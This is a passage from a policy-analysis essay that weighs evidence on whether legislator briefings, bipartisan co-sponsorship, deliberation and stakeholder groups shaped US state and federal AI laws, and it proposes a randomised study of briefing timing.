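The political setting has changed since 2021. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey from that period with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early AI lawmaking was often bipartisan, partly because the parties had no settled positions and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. A briefing today might therefore change fewer minds than one in 2021. Only 129 of the 7,355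 people contacted answered the survey, so it is weaker evidence of what legislators thought than the case studies are of what they did.

### Briefings on real bills

An experiment by the researcher Adam Zelizer came closer to testing the kind of meeting that campaigners hold. Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*.

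This design addresses the problem that legislators choose whether to attend. A legislator who agrees to a meeting may be unusually open-minded, but that should affect their view of all 16 bills, so Zelizer could compare each legislator's positions on the four bills covered in the briefing with their positions on the other twelve. The 75 legislators provide about 300 combinations of legislator and bill with a briefing and 900 without.

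The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. The study gives good reason to think briefings can matter, but it covers only one legislature, and a group of fellow legislators gave the briefings. Lawmakers might be less receptive to an outside organisation warning about human extinction.

### Do sponsors with cross-party support pass more bills?

Many of the meetings in Congress aimed to find sponsors from both parties. The main evidence that this helps comes from *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* by Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), who examined all public bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. For each member in each two-year Congress, they calculated the share of co-sponsors from the other party on each bill, then averaged it across the member's bills. One Republican, for example, had two bills with co-sponsors.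 Democrats were two of the five co-sponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so his figure was the average of 40% and 67%, or 53%.

They compared this share with a legislative effectiveness score, which measures how far a member's bills progress towards becoming law and averages 1.0. When the share of co-sponsors from the other party was one standard deviation higher (about 19 percentage points), a member's score was 0.08 points higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or about 8% and 6% of the average. Being a House committee chair was associated with a score 2.77 points higher, more than 30 times the House difference for co-sponsors. A campaign that recruits one chair may therefore gain more than one that recruits several ordinary members from the other party.

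Harbridge-Yong and colleagues compared each member with the same member in other Congresses, so a lasting talent for lawmaking does not explain the result. They also controlled for seniority, ideology, majority status, committee posts, election margins and the average number of co-sponsors. The controls cut the House estimate by more than half. The remaining association held across five decades, for both parties, and for important laws as well as minor ones.

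A member's score rose with the share of their co-sponsors who came from the other party until that share reached about half, then fell. Co-sponsoring the other party's bills did not directly improve a member's score, but members who did so attracted more support from the other party for their own bills. This gives organisers some reason to build lasting relationships instead of asking for a single signature.

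Dobson (2025), in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, found a similar pattern in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. With controls, an increase from 0% to 100% in the share of co-sponsors from the other party was associated with a score 0.164 points higher. Few legislators could make that change, and a more realistic increase of 20 percentage points would correspond to about 0.03 points, or 3% of a standard deviation. When Dobson allowed the benefit to level off and fall, it peaked at a share of about 45% and disappeared at around 90%. Dobson also found modest evidence that cross-party support mattered less where one party had a very secure majority, as Democrats do in California.

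Neither study randomly assigned co-sponsors to bills, so both may partly measure how easy the bills were to pass. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues acknowledge that some bills are such obvious improvements that their sponsors barely need to persuade anyone. Such a bill attracts both co-sponsors and votes. Comparing members with themselves does not remove this problem, because a member can introduce an easy bill in one Congress and a difficult one in the next.

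Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar easily passed their bill against non-consensual intimate images but stalled on frontier AI, a much harder subject. Sponsors can also make a bill easier to pass by weakening it, which would not show up in an effectiveness score.

### Counting state AI bills

State AI laws should offer a more direct test, but counts differ widely in what they include. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) found 260 AI measures introduced in 2025, of which 22 had passed by late June. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 210 bills that could affect private companies, with about 9% enacted or awaiting a governor's decision. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a much broader database of 1,065 bills, of which 219 (21%) had become law by August. Some bills in such databases only create task forces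 or allocate money.

The figures on sponsorship are even harder to compare. Dawson and colleagues attribute 173 of the 260 measures to Democrats, 84 to Republicans and only three to both parties. But Babwah Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of the 109 enacted in the first half of 2026.

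Bipartisan bills make up about 1% of the bills in one count and about a third of the laws in the other, but the researchers counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that bipartisan bills are far more likely to pass. When Babwah Brennen included only primary sponsors, the bipartisan shares fell to 11% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. Some sponsors may also have joined because a bill was already doing well. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues note that bills in Congress attract more co-sponsors as they progress.

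A fair test would compare bipartisan and single-party bills on the same subject, because passage rates differ greatly between subjects. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked at 386 bills from 2025. Of the 114 on "responsible governance", 44 (39%) had passed by October. Denford and colleagues suspect that most of these were uncontroversial plans for building institutions. The passage rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills protecting individuals.

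An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of governance bills and 10% of bills imposing duties on developers pass, whoever sponsors them. Legislators introduce 100 bipartisan bills and 100 single-party bills:

| | Governance bills | Developer-duty bills | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan | 80 (32 pass) | 20 (2 pass) | 34 |
| Single-party | 20 (8 pass) | 80 (8 pass) | 16 |

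The bipartisan bills pass more than twice as often entirely because of the subjects chosen, and their sponsorship has no effect.

Frontier laws may not need sponsors from both parties, since SB 53 did not have them and all three states with comprehensive frontier laws are led by Democrats. On other AI issues, the parties have often reached similar policies separately. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar services.

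### When people from different parties discuss AI

In a deliberation study, researchers typically ask a group of citizens for their views, give them balanced information, let them discuss it with each other and with experts, and then ask again. If 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans supported mandatory testing beforehand, and 78% and 62% did afterwards, the gap between the parties would have narrowed from 30 points to 16. But without a similar group that did not take part, the researchers could not be sure the discussion caused the change, because news about an AI incident during the study could have the same effect.

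Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in this kind of work, helped organise a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI on 9 December 2025. The Hoover Institution, which hosted the event, reports that about fifty people attended, including representatives of Meta and Cohere and two members of Congress from California, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ro Khanna. Its account gives no before-and-after figures, so it is not evidence that anyone's views changed or that the parties converged.

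At the symposium, Obernolte and Khanna both talked about public trust, misuse of AI and helping workers adapt. Khanna put more weight on preventing AI from replacing workers, while Obernolte stressed competitiveness and wanted regulation to come through existing sectors instead of a central authority. Obernolte also asked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to get a statutory basis and more resources. His draft bill six months later proposed a much larger budget for the center, but this is not evidence that the symposium persuaded him, because he already held that position when he spoke there.

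A study that found a large shift in citizens' views would not show whether legislators cared. Researchers could test this by sending a random half of a state's legislators the results for their own districts, then comparing how the two halves voted. A legislator might ignore a national average but take notice when local voters in both parties had come to support a rule.

### Evaluations of multi-stakeholder groups

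Evaluations of multi-stakeholder work on AI describe participants' experiences better than they measure results. Leibowicz studied two Partnership on AI projects: the governance of a competition to build deepfake detectors, and a voluntary framework for companies that make or distribute synthetic media. Eighteen institutions took part in at least one, including OpenAI, Google, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

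Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from these institutions and ten government policymakers who had not taken part. The interviews showed that trust between participants mattered, and that labels on AI-generated content give audiences only limited help in judging what they see. Including outsiders made the study less likely to repeat the participants' own view of their work. But seven of the 13 participants came from industry and only three from civil society. Some people also declined because of employer restrictions, and Leibowicz had worked on both projects.

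Researchers can learn from interviews why a company found a framework useful or hard to apply, but not what the company would have done without the framework or whether the framework influenced any law. To estimate the effect on companies, they would need to compare the policies of participants with those of similar companies that stayed out, before and after the framework appeared.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, tested a related assumption, that companies involve outsiders the way public guidance recommends. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including Partnership on AI, the OECD and the UN. The documents recommended involving stakeholders to redistribute power, understand a system's social setting, anticipate risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work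 on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies mostly consulted people for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules.

The sample was not representative, and most respondents came from an online platform that pays people to answer surveys. A single survey also cannot show whether practice would have been worse without the guidance. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a company's consultations as proof that outsiders influenced it. A company may listen carefully to customers without giving people harmed by its product any say.

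It is also hard to tell whether expert committees in government lead to new laws. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 US states had assigned committees to study AI, and earlier research found that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Committees may have helped by giving legislators usable proposals. But a legislature that already wants to regulate AI is also more likely to set up a committee, so the committee could reflect that interest rather than cause the law.

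### Other reasons lawmakers might act

Incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation for what happened in late 2026, since the summer's attacks by AI agents prompted both briefings and bills. Incidents don't explain earlier laws well, because California and New York had enacted theirs in 2025 and Illinois legislators had passed their bill by early July 2026.

Public opinion was favourable throughout. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Such broad support makes it safer for any politician to back a bill, but it does not easily explain why only three states had passed comprehensive frontier laws, because opinion was probably favourable in most other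 states too. Voters may also support a rule when asked but not care enough to choose a candidate because of it.

**Elections** explain more of the difference between states, because they decide who controls the legislature and the governor's office. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links AI legislation to Democratic leadership, younger electorates and the money to administer new rules. Party control seems to matter more for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Babwah Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted some kind of AI law by July 2026.

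Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues write in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) that the attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws "appears to have kick-started" efforts in several Democratic states, including New York's frontier law. If they are right, the attempted ban did more to speed up that law than many of the meetings held to promote it.

**Industry lobbying** can stop a bill, weaken it or help it pass. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed earlier state bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, even though it requires outside audits from 2028. A company's change of position may free legislators to vote for something they already supported. Lobbying is hard to separate from engagement because many of the meetings include the companies that lobby. A lecture published by the Hoover Institution reviews research on why lobbyists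 are valuable and finds that personal connections with policymakers seem to matter more than expertise. An AI briefing might also work by creating a relationship with the legislator, whatever information it contains.

### A study that could separate these causes

Organisers could learn much more by randomising the order in which they offer briefings. They would list every legislator in several states expected to vote on AI bills, then pair legislators of the same party and chamber with similar records on technology. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which legislator is invited before the session and which after the main votes. A small group such as ControlAI has to approach legislators in some order anyway, so randomising the order would add little burden.

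An incident, a swing in public opinion or a new lobbying campaign would reach both groups. Because chance decided who was in each, any lasting difference between them should come from the early invitations. Researchers would have to compare everyone invited early with everyone invited late, including those who declined, because comparing only those who attended would reintroduce the self-selection that randomisation was meant to remove.

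They could then estimate the effect of attending:

effect on those who attend = difference in support between the groups ÷ difference in attendance

Suppose 40% of the early group attend before the vote and nobody in the late group does. If 30% of the early group and 26% of the late group then co-sponsor the bill, the difference is 4 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 0.40 gives an effect of 10 percentage points on those who attended, assuming an invitation has no effect on people who decline it.

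Researchers would need about 2,000 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 26% and 30%, by the usual statistical standard. The two groups together would include more than half of all state legislators in the United States, and California has only 120. Zelizer's method would help, because organisers could prepare briefings on several AI bills and choose at random which ones to discuss with each legislator. Comparing the same legislator across bills removes much of the variation that makes large groups necessary.

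A further group could meet the same staff for the same length of time to discuss an unrelated subject. If its members became as likely to support the AI bills as those briefed on AI, the effect would come from personal contact rather than the information. Organisers could also randomly assign some legislators to individual briefings and others to sessions with members of the opposing party, to test whether bringing the parties together adds anything. None of the studies of co-sponsorship can test this.

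The researchers should choose their measures in advance and take them from public records of co-sponsorship, amendments, committee votes and final votes. They should also check what legislators supported, because an amendment that keeps independent audits in a bill and one that removes them would both count as activity, but only the first would suit an organiser who wants more oversight. A short quiz for both groups would show whether the early group had learned anything. Someone other than the organiser should run the analysis and publish it even if the briefings had no effect.

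Some members of the late group would hear about the briefings from colleagues, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers could reduce this by randomising whole committees or chambers, but would then have far fewer units to compare. As a compromise, they could brief a quarter of the members in some committees and three-quarters in others, and see whether unbriefed members also changed their positions.

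This method would not work for an annual summit or a single expert report, because there are too few of them to randomise. It would also measure effects on votes more reliably than effects on laws, because a few extra votes change whether a bill passes only when it is already close to a majority.
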